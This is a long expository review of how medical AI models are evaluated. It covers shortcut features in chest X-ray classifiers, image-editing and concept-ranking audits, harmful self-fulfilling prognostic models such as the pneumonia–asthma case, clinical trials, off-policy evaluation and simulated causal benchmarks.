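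To reproduce the practice of taking positive and negative images from different sources, DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific papers, with 112,120 NIH images of patients without the disease. A network trained on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same dataset but 0.76 on images from Spain, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. When they trained on the Spanish data instead, whose positive and negative images came from the same region but from separate collections, the AUROC fell from 0.995 internally to 0.70 on the first dataset. Simpler models showed a similar gap. The gap also persisted when the team counted only Spanish cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in what the labels meant does not explain it.

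To find the features responsible, the team drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. The team then swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In the image without the disease, the predicted probability rose from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and by their reported p-value only four raised the output more than the marker swap did. In the COVID-19 image, the swap lowered the probability only from nearly 100% to 99%, so other features were enough to keep the prediction positive. Because the test used a single pair of images, it shows that a marker can have a large effect, but not how often markers decide the result.

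Saliency maps are a poor warning sign on their own. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared a saliency measure between NIH images and CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. The median was clearly lower at Stanford for five of the six findings, but almost the same in both collections when all findings were pooled (1.60 and 1.59), so a hospital that monitored only the pooled median would have missed the difference.

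External validation can also miss a shortcut if it also exists at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays passed through the body, in both datasets. Some of the remaining 0.76 may therefore come from such features. Better data collection helps, at least with the shortcuts people check for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

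### Chest drains and newer models

Both studies used older networks, but recent tests still find signs of shortcuts in newer, much larger models trained on images together with text. Researchers often study one shortcut, the chest drain, which is a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A model that detects the drain identifies patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. An earlier study of a network trained on NIH images found an AUROC of 0.940 for images with drains and 0.770 for images without.

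Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, studied MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They kept its image network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap, though the predicted probabilities were too extreme. They also saw signs of a drain shortcut in how the model's confidence grows in its later layers, but this evidence is weak because a collapsed lung is itself a local feature that could have the same effect.

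The small gap isn't reassuring either, because separate AUROCs for the two groups leave out comparisons between them. The drain can't help the model rank images that all show one. It misleads the model when the model compares a recovered patient who still has a drain with a new patient who has a collapsed lung and no drain.

Reliable labels for drains are also scarce. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images and found drains in three that an automatic labeller had marked as having none. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a drain detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, and kept only the images with the detector's most confident predictions.

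### Editing one feature at a time

Image editing can test whether a classifier relies on the disease or on a treatment device, without finding suitable real patients. An evaluator takes an X-ray with a collapsed lung and a drain, removes the collapse without changing anything else, and runs the classifier on both versions. The predicted probability should fall sharply if the classifier relies on the disease, but will stay high if it relies on the drain. Because the edit is an intervention on one patient's image, differences in age, scanner or hospital can't explain the result.

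Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, did this with a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They trained the model on 487,680 chest X-rays with report text or lists of findings, so that a written description could steer the result. To edit an X-ray, the program first adds noise to it and records the information needed to rebuild the original. It then removes the noise step by step. Inside an "edit mask" drawn around the collapsed lung, it steers the image towards the text "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal X-ray. A "keep mask" covers the drain, and the program restores the original content there after every step. Outside both masks, it allows small changes without guidance from the text, so that the edited area blends in.

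The keep mask is needed because the diffusion model learned from the same kind of data as the classifiers. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an older editing method, LANCE, to remove a collapsed lung from an X-ray, it also removed the drain.

They tested two classifiers for each disease. The first COVID-19 classifier learned from positive and negative images that came from different sources, and the second from positive and negative images that came from the same source. For pneumothorax, the first classifier learned from CANDID-PTX, a dataset in which only 1% of images show a drain without a collapsed lung. The second learned from another dataset and also had to outline the collapsed area and the drain.

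| Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, diagnosis only | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, with outlining | 93.7% | 81.7% |

None of the edited images should show the disease, so accuracy on them is the share that the classifier labelled negative. The first COVID-19 classifier labelled 94.5% of them positive. The pneumothorax results are the strongest evidence for the method, because the two classifiers were almost equally accurate on real images and only the edited images distinguished them. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, too few to distinguish the classifiers reliably, whereas editing produced more than 600.

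### When the editor is at fault

A classifier can also fail this test because the edit was bad. The editor may have left traces of the disease, or added something that triggers a false positive. Pérez-García and colleagues use the second classifier in each pair as their main check. If the collapsed lung were still visible, that classifier should have detected it too, but it classified 82% of the edited images as negative. This is good evidence that most of the edits removed the disease, but weaker evidence that they added no artefacts, because a slight blur might affect the first classifier and not the second.

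A sham edit, in which the editor redraws the same region of a healthy lung without adding or removing disease, would test for that. The X-ray model's output should barely change. DeGrave and colleagues' random patches served a similar purpose.

Pérez-García and colleagues also used a separate image-text model to discard edits in which the change in the picture did not match the change in the description. They measured unwanted movement by adding fluid to images of healthy lungs and checking whether a program that outlines lungs still found the original borders. Its overlap score was 95.5 before editing, 93.9 after RadEdit and about 80 or lower after LANCE. The researchers concede that the image-text model may be biased, that it doesn't catch the artefacts of older editors, and that no editor can rule out unwanted changes. An earlier study, whose set-up they followed, had already found that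 pneumothorax classifiers do worse on real X-rays with a drain and no collapsed lung. This makes the direction of the result credible, but the exact figure of 17.9% depends on the editor.

The same doubt applies to tests of newer models. *RoentMod* (2025) added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and ran several existing models on them, including two foundation models (large networks meant for reuse in many tasks). In every model, adding one finding changed the scores for all the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the score for a hernia. The paper takes this as likely evidence of shortcuts, though some of the changes may be reasonable because lung diseases often occur together. Both foundation models also tended to report fluid whichever finding was added, which could be a fault in the models or a haze left by the image editing.

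### Searching for unsuspected shortcuts

Researchers have to suspect a shortcut before they can edit it out. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) automate the search for possible shortcuts in models that take images and text and answer in words. A separate model first scores each image for thousands of concepts, such as "tattoo" or "hair". For each concept, the method then finds the direction in the tested model's internal activations that best predicts these scores. Finally, it calculates how much a small step in that direction would change the probability of an answer such as "malignant", and ranks concepts with large, consistent effects highest.

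To test the ranking, the team made simple images with known features, such as squares and circles, and trained models to rely on them to different degrees. They measured each feature's true effect by comparing the model's output on balanced sets of images with and without it. The scores tracked the true effects for six of the eight feature pairs, but failed for left versus right and top versus bottom. This is a serious gap for chest X-rays, where the patient's position is a known shortcut.

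A harder test used a feature that counted against the correct label in training but appeared alongside it in the audit images. Visual concept ranking found the true direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates concepts with the model's answers, without using its internal workings. The test was designed to mislead the correlation method, which tracked the true effects slightly better than visual concept ranking when the audit images resembled the training images. But auditors often have no access to the training data, so they can't know whether their images resemble it.

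On photographs of skin, the method identified dermatologists' purple ink marks, a shortcut known from earlier models. When the team drew purple dots on artificial images of healthy skin, the predicted probability of malignancy rose in the cases the ranking had indicated. On chest X-rays, one of the top concepts for telling normal from abnormal was "wiring", which corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The team tested small, open models from the OpenFlamingo family, released in 2023. The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial models that they can only query.

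### Training on evidence that holds across hospitals

Developers can try to train a model that doesn't use shortcuts, instead of looking for them afterwards. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from how patients enter a dataset. Suppose a memory clinic enrols older patients with Alzheimer's disease and younger healthy volunteers. Brain volume and memory scores both decline with age, so low values will seem to confirm the diagnosis partly because they reflect older age. This evidence is misleading at a clinic with a different age mix.

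DISCERN looks for the combination of measurements, U, that captures how patients in the same disease state differ between hospitals. It then subtracts what U alone says about the disease:

evidence = log [p(all measurements | disease) / p(all measurements | no disease)] − log [p(U | disease) / p(U | no disease)]

In the example, U would stand for age. Brain volume still counts, but only relative to what is normal at that age.

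The mathematical guarantee holds only under strong assumptions. It requires at least three training cohorts that enrol patients differently but measure them in the same way. Within each disease state, the underlying variables must follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and correlations everywhere. The new hospital can differ only in ways that the training cohorts cover.

When Zhu and colleagues gave the method the true underlying variables in simulated data and reversed the enrolment pattern, its AUROC for the hidden disease state was 0.883, compared with 0.043 without the correction. In a second simulation, with more complex disease mechanisms, the AUROC was 0.825 with the correction and 0.265 without it. Correcting along a random direction instead of U barely helped. But when the method had to learn the underlying variables from the raw measurements, as it would in a hospital,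 the AUROC fell to 0.118 in the first simulation and 0.306 in the second, both worse than guessing.

The results on real patients are mixed. For predicting deaths in intensive care, DISCERN raised the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.818 when the model was transferred from one American database to another, and from 0.777 to 0.812 in the other direction. Versions without the correction stayed near 0.788 and 0.782, so the correction accounts for most of the gain. However, an existing method with a different network reached 0.820 in the first direction. Patient measurements also differ between the databases, which breaks one of the method's assumptions. On Alzheimer's data, an earlier variant did worse than an ordinary model (0.711 against 0.738). Zhu and colleagues call the clinical results exploratory and do not claim to have recovered a real disease state. They did not test the method on chest X-rays.

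### When the hospital is useful information

Removing everything specific to a hospital can make predictions worse. In the first simulation, when the new cohort had an even stronger version of the original enrolment pattern, the uncorrected model reached 0.995 and DISCERN only 0.880, because the correction discarded a pattern that was informative in that cohort.

A patient at a hospital where pneumonia is common is more likely to have it, and a calibrated model should reflect that. The safest place for this information is the model's intercept, where the hospital can see and change it. If it is hidden in the image features, the model carries it to hospitals where it is wrong. Zech and colleagues note that their Mount Sinai labels counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, so part of the 34.2% prevalence recorded there reflects how the team labelled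 reports rather than how many patients had the disease.

Portable scanners are a harder case, because hospitals everywhere use them for patients too ill to travel to the X-ray department. A model that associates them with pneumonia may therefore pass external validation. But the doctor already knows how ill the patient is. Suppose that knowledge puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the appearance of the lungs should triple the odds, which gives 43%. If the model also doubles the odds because it recognises the portable scanner, a doctor who combines its result with their own estimate arrives at 60%, because the severity of the illness has been counted twice.

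Whether a feature is legitimate also depends on the task. A chest drain may help a model sort an archive of old X-rays by diagnosis. But Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on drains could miss patients with a collapsed lung in an emergency department, because these patients arrive without drains.

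## Pneumonia and asthma: accurate predictions that would harm patients

An X-ray model can detect a chest drain, which shows that doctors have already treated the patient. Treatment can also distort a model's predictions when it isn't among the inputs, because it changes which patients survive. In the best-known example, a mid-1990s research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home, which is cheaper and, for people who don't need a hospital bed, safer.

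Cooper and colleagues published the comparison of methods in 1997. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

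The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that other patients may not reach care as quickly. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that made them low-risk.

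The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but a person could change its asthma weight by hand.

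### Risk under current care and risk under a chosen treatment

The asthma patients in the records got intensive care, so we can't tell from the records how many would have died at home. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary hospital care.

| | Patients | Deaths the model predicts | Deaths under current care | Deaths if asthma patients go home |
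|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| No asthma | 900 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | 95 | 110 |

The model's predictions of 5% and 10% are exactly right. But if the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk below 8% at home, it sends home all 100 asthma patients, and 15 more of them die. External validation wouldn't reveal the danger if doctors at the other hospital also send asthma patients to intensive care, because the predictions would be accurate there too.

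Causal inference has a notation for the difference. P(Y | X) is the probability of outcome Y among patients with features X, under whatever care they received. P(Y | do(a), X) is the probability if somebody gave treatment a to all such patients. In the example, P(death | asthma) is 5%, but P(death | do(home care), asthma) is 20%. If X includes everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, the two are related by

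P(Y | X) = sum over treatments a of P(a | X) × P(Y | do(a), X)

The risk under current care is therefore an average of the risks under each treatment, weighted by how often doctors choose that treatment. At a hospital that sends 80% of asthma patients to intensive care and 20% home, the risk would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%. Asthma is equally dangerous at both hospitals, and only how often doctors choose each treatment differs.

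Records can be used to estimate the risk under each treatment only if some asthma patients received each one and the records include the doctors' reasons for choosing it. If doctors sent home only the mildest cases, home care would look safer than it is. Confounding by indication causes a related problem for generative models that simulate the effect of adding a drug.

### Finding the pattern by reading the model

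Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% had died. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which gives each feature its own curve, adds a few terms for pairs of features, and sums them all to get the log odds of death. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. On these data, using a model that people could read did not reduce discrimination.

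The new model also learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Its curves showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care. Patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, was not measured had a lower predicted risk too, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

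They suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the illustration, removing the term would give asthma patients a predicted risk of about 10%, half their risk at home. The correct figure must come from a source other than these records. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because the model might recover part of the pattern from wheezing, which the dataset also records.

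Inspection also works only if somebody notices that the pattern looks wrong. If intensive care had lowered the death rate of asthma patients from 20% to 10% instead of 5%, the model would have shown no effect of asthma. A doctor reading the curves might then have seen nothing odd, even though sending these patients home would have doubled their risk of death.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

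If a hospital did send the asthma patients home, the patients the model ranked at lowest risk would die twice as often as the others, and the AUROC of the two-group model would fall from 0.53 to 0.45. In other situations, acting on a harmful prediction makes the model look better. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support for that reason, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the prediction was wrong.

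*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours, which have a worse prognosis, respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help.

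Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survive six months. A model that predicts these survival rates has an AUROC of 0.60. The centre then stops giving radiotherapy to patients whose predicted survival is below 60%, and only 30 of those with fast-growing tumours survive. The AUROC rises to 0.70, even though 20 more patients die.

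Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. Patients either receive a treatment or don't, the outcome is yes or no, and the model divides patients into two groups by a single feature. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if outcomes get worse for either group.

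If doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment helps both these patients and those with a poor predicted outcome, the model is always self-fulfilling. If doctors previously treated everyone, the model is also harmful, because patients with a poor predicted outcome lose a treatment that works. Both results hold however accurate the model was on historical data.

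The reason is that only one group's care changes, so the AUROC rises only when the gap between the groups' outcomes widens. That can happen because patients with a good prognosis do even better, or because those with a poor prognosis do even worse. What a change in AUROC means therefore depends on what doctors did before:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
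|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the asthma example in the third. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful self-fulfilling models when the treatment helped some patients and hurt others. The AUROC could rise by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not extreme.

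### Monitoring a model that changes care

A calibration check would have shown a problem at the cancer centre, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But a model that helps patients can also lose its calibration. If doctors give statins to every patient with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have heart attacks than the model predicted.

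Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that changes treatment stays calibrated only if the change has no effect on the predicted outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If radiotherapy had not prolonged survival, withholding it would have left the predictions calibrated and achieved the centre's aim of sparing patients the side effects.

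Even so, it undermines a common way of supervising deployed models. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive performance. A hospital that follows such guidance could keep a harmful model because its AUROC rose, or withdraw a useful one because its AUROC fell. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the possibility that the Epic Sepsis Model was useful despite its low AUROC.

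Retraining on recent data, a common remedy for a model whose performance has declined, could make the harm permanent. At the cancer centre, a retrained model would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It would be well calibrated, and the lower figure would seem to justify withholding radiotherapy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, including people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer gives them the treatment.

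*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome. This would weaken the feedback loop, but such patients are probably not typical. A doctor may have ignored the prediction because the patient looked stronger than the record suggested.

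The table of AUROC changes is also hard to apply. Most hospitals treat some patients in each group before they adopt a model, and AUROC can change because the mix of patients changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for reviewing models that hospitals deployed without a proper evaluation. Comparing death rates before and after deployment is more direct, but other changes in care during the same period can distort the result.

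### Judging a model by what happens to patients

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose some caregivers to use the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025), which van Amsterdam co-wrote, extends this idea to the development of medical AI. It proposes that developers first choose the patient outcome they want to improve, then work out which decision could improve it, and only then choose the data and the model.

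One of their examples is a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the disease takes an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much, so developers have correct labels only for patients whose doctors ordered a scan. If a hospital uses the model only on those patients, it may avoid some unnecessary scans, but it won't find the people whom doctors overlook. If it uses the model on everyone with an ECG, the prevalence of the disease and the share of correct alerts will both differ from those in the test data. Developers can't tell from the test score which use would help patients more, or whether either would help.

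Hospital staff also have limited time. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) analysed 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals and found that a sepsis algorithm with a higher AUROC could be less effective in use than one with a lower AUROC, even when each used its best alert threshold. This result was calculated from past records, so it doesn't show how many patients either algorithm would save.

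Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) apply a similar argument to large language models in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They accept that benchmarks help researchers develop methods and select promising models, but argue that no benchmark can establish that a model is ready for patients. Hospitals should therefore require other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow patients from the time the model is introduced. In an earlier abstract, they claimed only that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness. The asthma example supports the stronger claim, because even a perfect score on existing records would not have shown what happens when doctors change the treatment.

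### High scores that failed and modest scores that helped

Zhang and colleagues write that many models with top benchmark scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. IBM, for example, publicised agreement of up to 96% between its Watson for Oncology system and a panel of specialists on lung cancer. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with a Korean study of colon cancer, where strict agreement was 48.9% overall and about 20% for patients aged 70 or over. The cancers and hospitals were different, so the gap doesn't measure a decline in the system's performance. Agreement with doctors also isn't evidence that patients do better.

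Ram (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, cites a clearer case, in which Bean and colleagues found a gap of 61 percentage points between language models' performance in evaluation and their performance when patients used them as a medical assistant. A plausible reason, given by Reiter (2026) in *AI in Healthcare*, is that real people get confused, forget things and misunderstand, whereas most studies that report impressive performance assume perfect data.

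There is less evidence that models with modest scores help. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* describes a 2025 study of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, in which AI assistance made 23 of 24 clinicians more accurate. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, rose from 37.7 to 45.5 out of 100. These scores are for the clinicians, not the model, and clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI alone. The study measured diagnoses, not whether patients kept their sight.

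*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) suggests how imperfect advice might still help. The researchers first tested a model's treatment recommendations on the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, with particular attention to complex cases. They then studied clinicians and found signs of what they call "advice adaptation", in which advice affects a clinician's reasoning even if the clinician doesn't simply accept it. A retrospective test that assumes doctors follow every recommendation would miss this effect, whether it helps or harms.

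### Trials are slow and models change

Trials are expensive, and a model may be out of date before its trial ends. According to a report by the American Medical Association and DiMe, a digital medicine society, many systems in the published literature no longer resemble those in use. Epic, for example, released its second sepsis model a year after the Michigan study of the first. The number of products is another obstacle. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) counts more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools that the US regulator has cleared.

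Joshi and colleagues concede that even adaptive trials, which change their design as results arrive, may not keep up. They accept two kinds of evidence as steps towards a trial. One is a silent trial, in which a model runs on current patients but doctors don't see its output. In a silent trial of a model for blocked kidneys in infants, the model's performance deteriorated because the babies' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys and the image format differed from those in the training data.

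The other is off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the model. A simple version keeps only patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation and weights each by 1/P(a | X), where P(a | X) is the chance that a patient with recorded features X received treatment a. In the illustration, the hospital sends 80 of 100 asthma patients to intensive care and 20 home, where 4 of the 20 die. Each patient sent home counts five times, so the method correctly estimates that 20 would die if all 100 went home. If doctors had used information missing from the records to send home only the mildest cases, the estimate would be too low.

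*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends a related approach, target trial emulation. Researchers write the protocol for the randomised trial they would like to run, including who is eligible and what staff do after an alert, and then imitate it as closely as possible with existing records. The asthma model shows how much these kinds of evidence differ:

| Evidence | Would it expose the danger to asthma patients? |
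|---|---|
| Benchmark or external validation | No, if doctors there also give them intensive care |
| Silent trial | No, because their care doesn't change |
| Off-policy evaluation or target trial emulation | Only if some went home and the records explain why |
| Randomised trial | Yes, if it is large enough or reports their results separately |

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* ranks silent evaluation second only to a live trial or monitored deployment. That ranking suits failures caused by new data, but clinicians don't act on a model's output in a silent trial, so the trial can't test the effect of doing so. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu (2026) is suitably cautious about numerical tests. A model with an AUROC of 0.961 failed two of the five checks, and passing all five would only qualify a model for a silent trial.

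Researchers also disagree less about trials than the complaint about speed suggests. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* argues that tools that determine diagnosis or treatment may need randomised trials, while those that only save clinicians time may not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept smaller clinical studies when a cluster trial isn't feasible. The DiMe report looks for lessons from deployment that hold across technologies. These lessons don't depend on a single version, but they give weaker evidence about any particular model.

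How long a trial takes depends partly on what it measures. In the illustration, sending asthma patients home raises overall deaths from 9.5% to 11%. A trial that randomises individual patients would need about 6,400 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If the researchers planned to compare asthma patients separately, they would need only about 75 of them in each arm, which means recruiting roughly 750 pneumonia patients per arm. A cluster trial would need more patients. But the researchers would have to suspect a problem with asthma beforehand, which is a good reason to read the model before testing it on patients.

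## Simulated patients with known causes as a test of robustness

The 20% death rate for asthma patients sent home was invented because no hospital's records contain the real rate. A synthetic intervention study uses invented data systematically. Researchers write down which variables cause which, generate patients from those rules and train a model on them. Then they change one rule, generate new patients and test the model on them. Because they wrote the rules, they know what it should predict. Editing an X-ray is a similar test, but an image editor can alter more than intended, while a simulation changes only the chosen rule.

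The rules usually take the form of a structural causal model. This consists of a set of variables, an equation that computes each one from its direct causes and random noise, and a distribution for the noise (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025, *CausalProfiler*). An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged.

### A scanner that predicts severity

Three equations are enough to show how a benchmark can pick the wrong model:

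- severity = a coin toss, so half the patients are severely ill
- laboratory sign = matches severity in 80% of patients
- scanner = matches severity in 90% of patients

The last equation describes the training hospital's practice of sending most severely ill patients to scanner A and most others to scanner B. The intervention replaces this equation with a second coin toss, as if a new hospital used whichever scanner was free. It leaves severity and the laboratory sign unchanged.

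If a yes-or-no feature matches severity for the same share m of severely ill and milder patients, its AUROC is also m. A severely ill patient outranks a milder one when the feature is right for both, with probability m². The two tie when it is right for only one of them, with probability 2m(1 − m). Ties count half, so the AUROC is m² + m(1 − m) = m.

| Model uses | AUROC, training hospital | AUROC, scanners assigned at random |
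|---|---|---|
| Laboratory sign | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scanner | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.65 |

On the training hospital's data, the scanner predicts severe illness better than the laboratory sign does, and the model that uses both predicts better than either alone. After the intervention, the sign alone is best. The last row is the most realistic, since developers normally give a model every available column. That model multiplies the odds of severe illness by 4 if the sign is present and divides them by 4 if it is absent. It also divides the odds by 9 if the patient was scanned on scanner B and multiplies them by 9 otherwise. A patient who has the sign and was scanned on scanner B therefore gets odds of 4/9, or a risk of 31%. At the new hospital, 80% of such patients are severely ill.

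More training data wouldn't help, because 31% is the correct figure for the training hospital. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this in a similar simulation, in which the relation between a misleading feature and the outcome reverses. The squared prediction error rose about 18-fold, however many patients the model had trained on.

How much a model's performance drops depends on the intervention the tester chooses. If the new hospital reserved scanner A for mild cases, so that the scanner matched severity in only 10% of patients, the AUROC of the model using both features would be 0.15. An intervention can also change more than one thing. The test data in *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) remove the link between a misleading feature and the outcome, but they also make the feature much more variable. A model might therefore fail on these data because of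 the extreme values rather than the lost link.

Testers can test robustness without AUROC by generating each patient twice with the same random noise, changing only the scanner. The illness is the same both times, so the prediction should be too. For a patient without the laboratory sign, the prediction of the model that uses both features rises from 3% on scanner B to 69% on scanner A.

### Hospitals where the same finding means different things

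*Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (Segal, Fieggen and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator from Oxford that generates patients at several hospitals. It computes each patient's log odds of the outcome from weighted features, combinations of features and noise. Users can set how common the outcome is at each hospital, how risk differs by age or sex, and how much a feature's weight varies between hospitals. They can also add missing values, irrelevant features and changes over time.

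The team tested four kinds of model on 5,000 simulated patients. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.833, random forests 0.850, gradient boosting 0.856 and XGBoost 0.884. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, and XGBoost is a popular version of it.

The main experiment used eight hospitals and adjusted about half of the feature weights separately for each one. The team increased the size of these adjustments in steps, trained the models at 80% of the hospitals and tested them at the others. As the hospitals became less alike, the three tree-based models lost more AUROC at the unseen hospitals, until the loss levelled off. Logistic regression lost little. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the training data for testing, did not fully reveal this loss.

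A likely reason is that flexible models can learn local patterns, which raises their cross-validation scores when the held-back patients come from the same hospitals. Logistic regression without hospital-specific terms learns one average weight per feature, which works about as well at a new hospital as at the old ones. That doesn't make it the better choice, because XGBoost started 0.05 ahead in the first test and, with a similar lead, would have to lose 0.05 more than logistic regression before the ranking reversed. Each of the five trials also held out only one or two hospitals.

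A simulator's settings also need checking. Segal and colleagues make an outcome more common at one hospital by lowering the risk score above which a patient counts as ill. Patients there have the same findings as elsewhere, but more of them get the diagnosis. This changes the relation between features and outcome as well as the prevalence, so a tester who changes the prevalence setting and sees a model fail could wrongly attribute the failure to prevalence alone.

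### Generating more of the patients who are rare

Test sets often contain too few members of a subgroup to measure how well a model works for them. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) gives an example in which only two people in the test set had a particular combination of race and age. Its method, 3S Testing, trains a generative model on the real test set, generates many synthetic records of people in the subgroup, and measures the prediction model's accuracy on them.

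The team checked the estimates against accuracy on a much larger set of real data that the method had not seen. Across five medical and financial datasets, estimates for subgroups defined by two features were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points, compared with 20.3 when the team used only the real test set. This is a clear improvement, but a 12-point error is still too large for deciding whether a model is safe for a particular group.

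Generated data can give a less noisy estimate for a small group than the real data they came from, because the generator learns how features and outcomes go together in the whole test set and applies this to the group. But a disease that behaves differently in that group may look ordinary in the generated patients, and such a difference is one of the things a subgroup test should find. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method can fail when there are only a handful of real examples. They recommend training several generators and using the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty.

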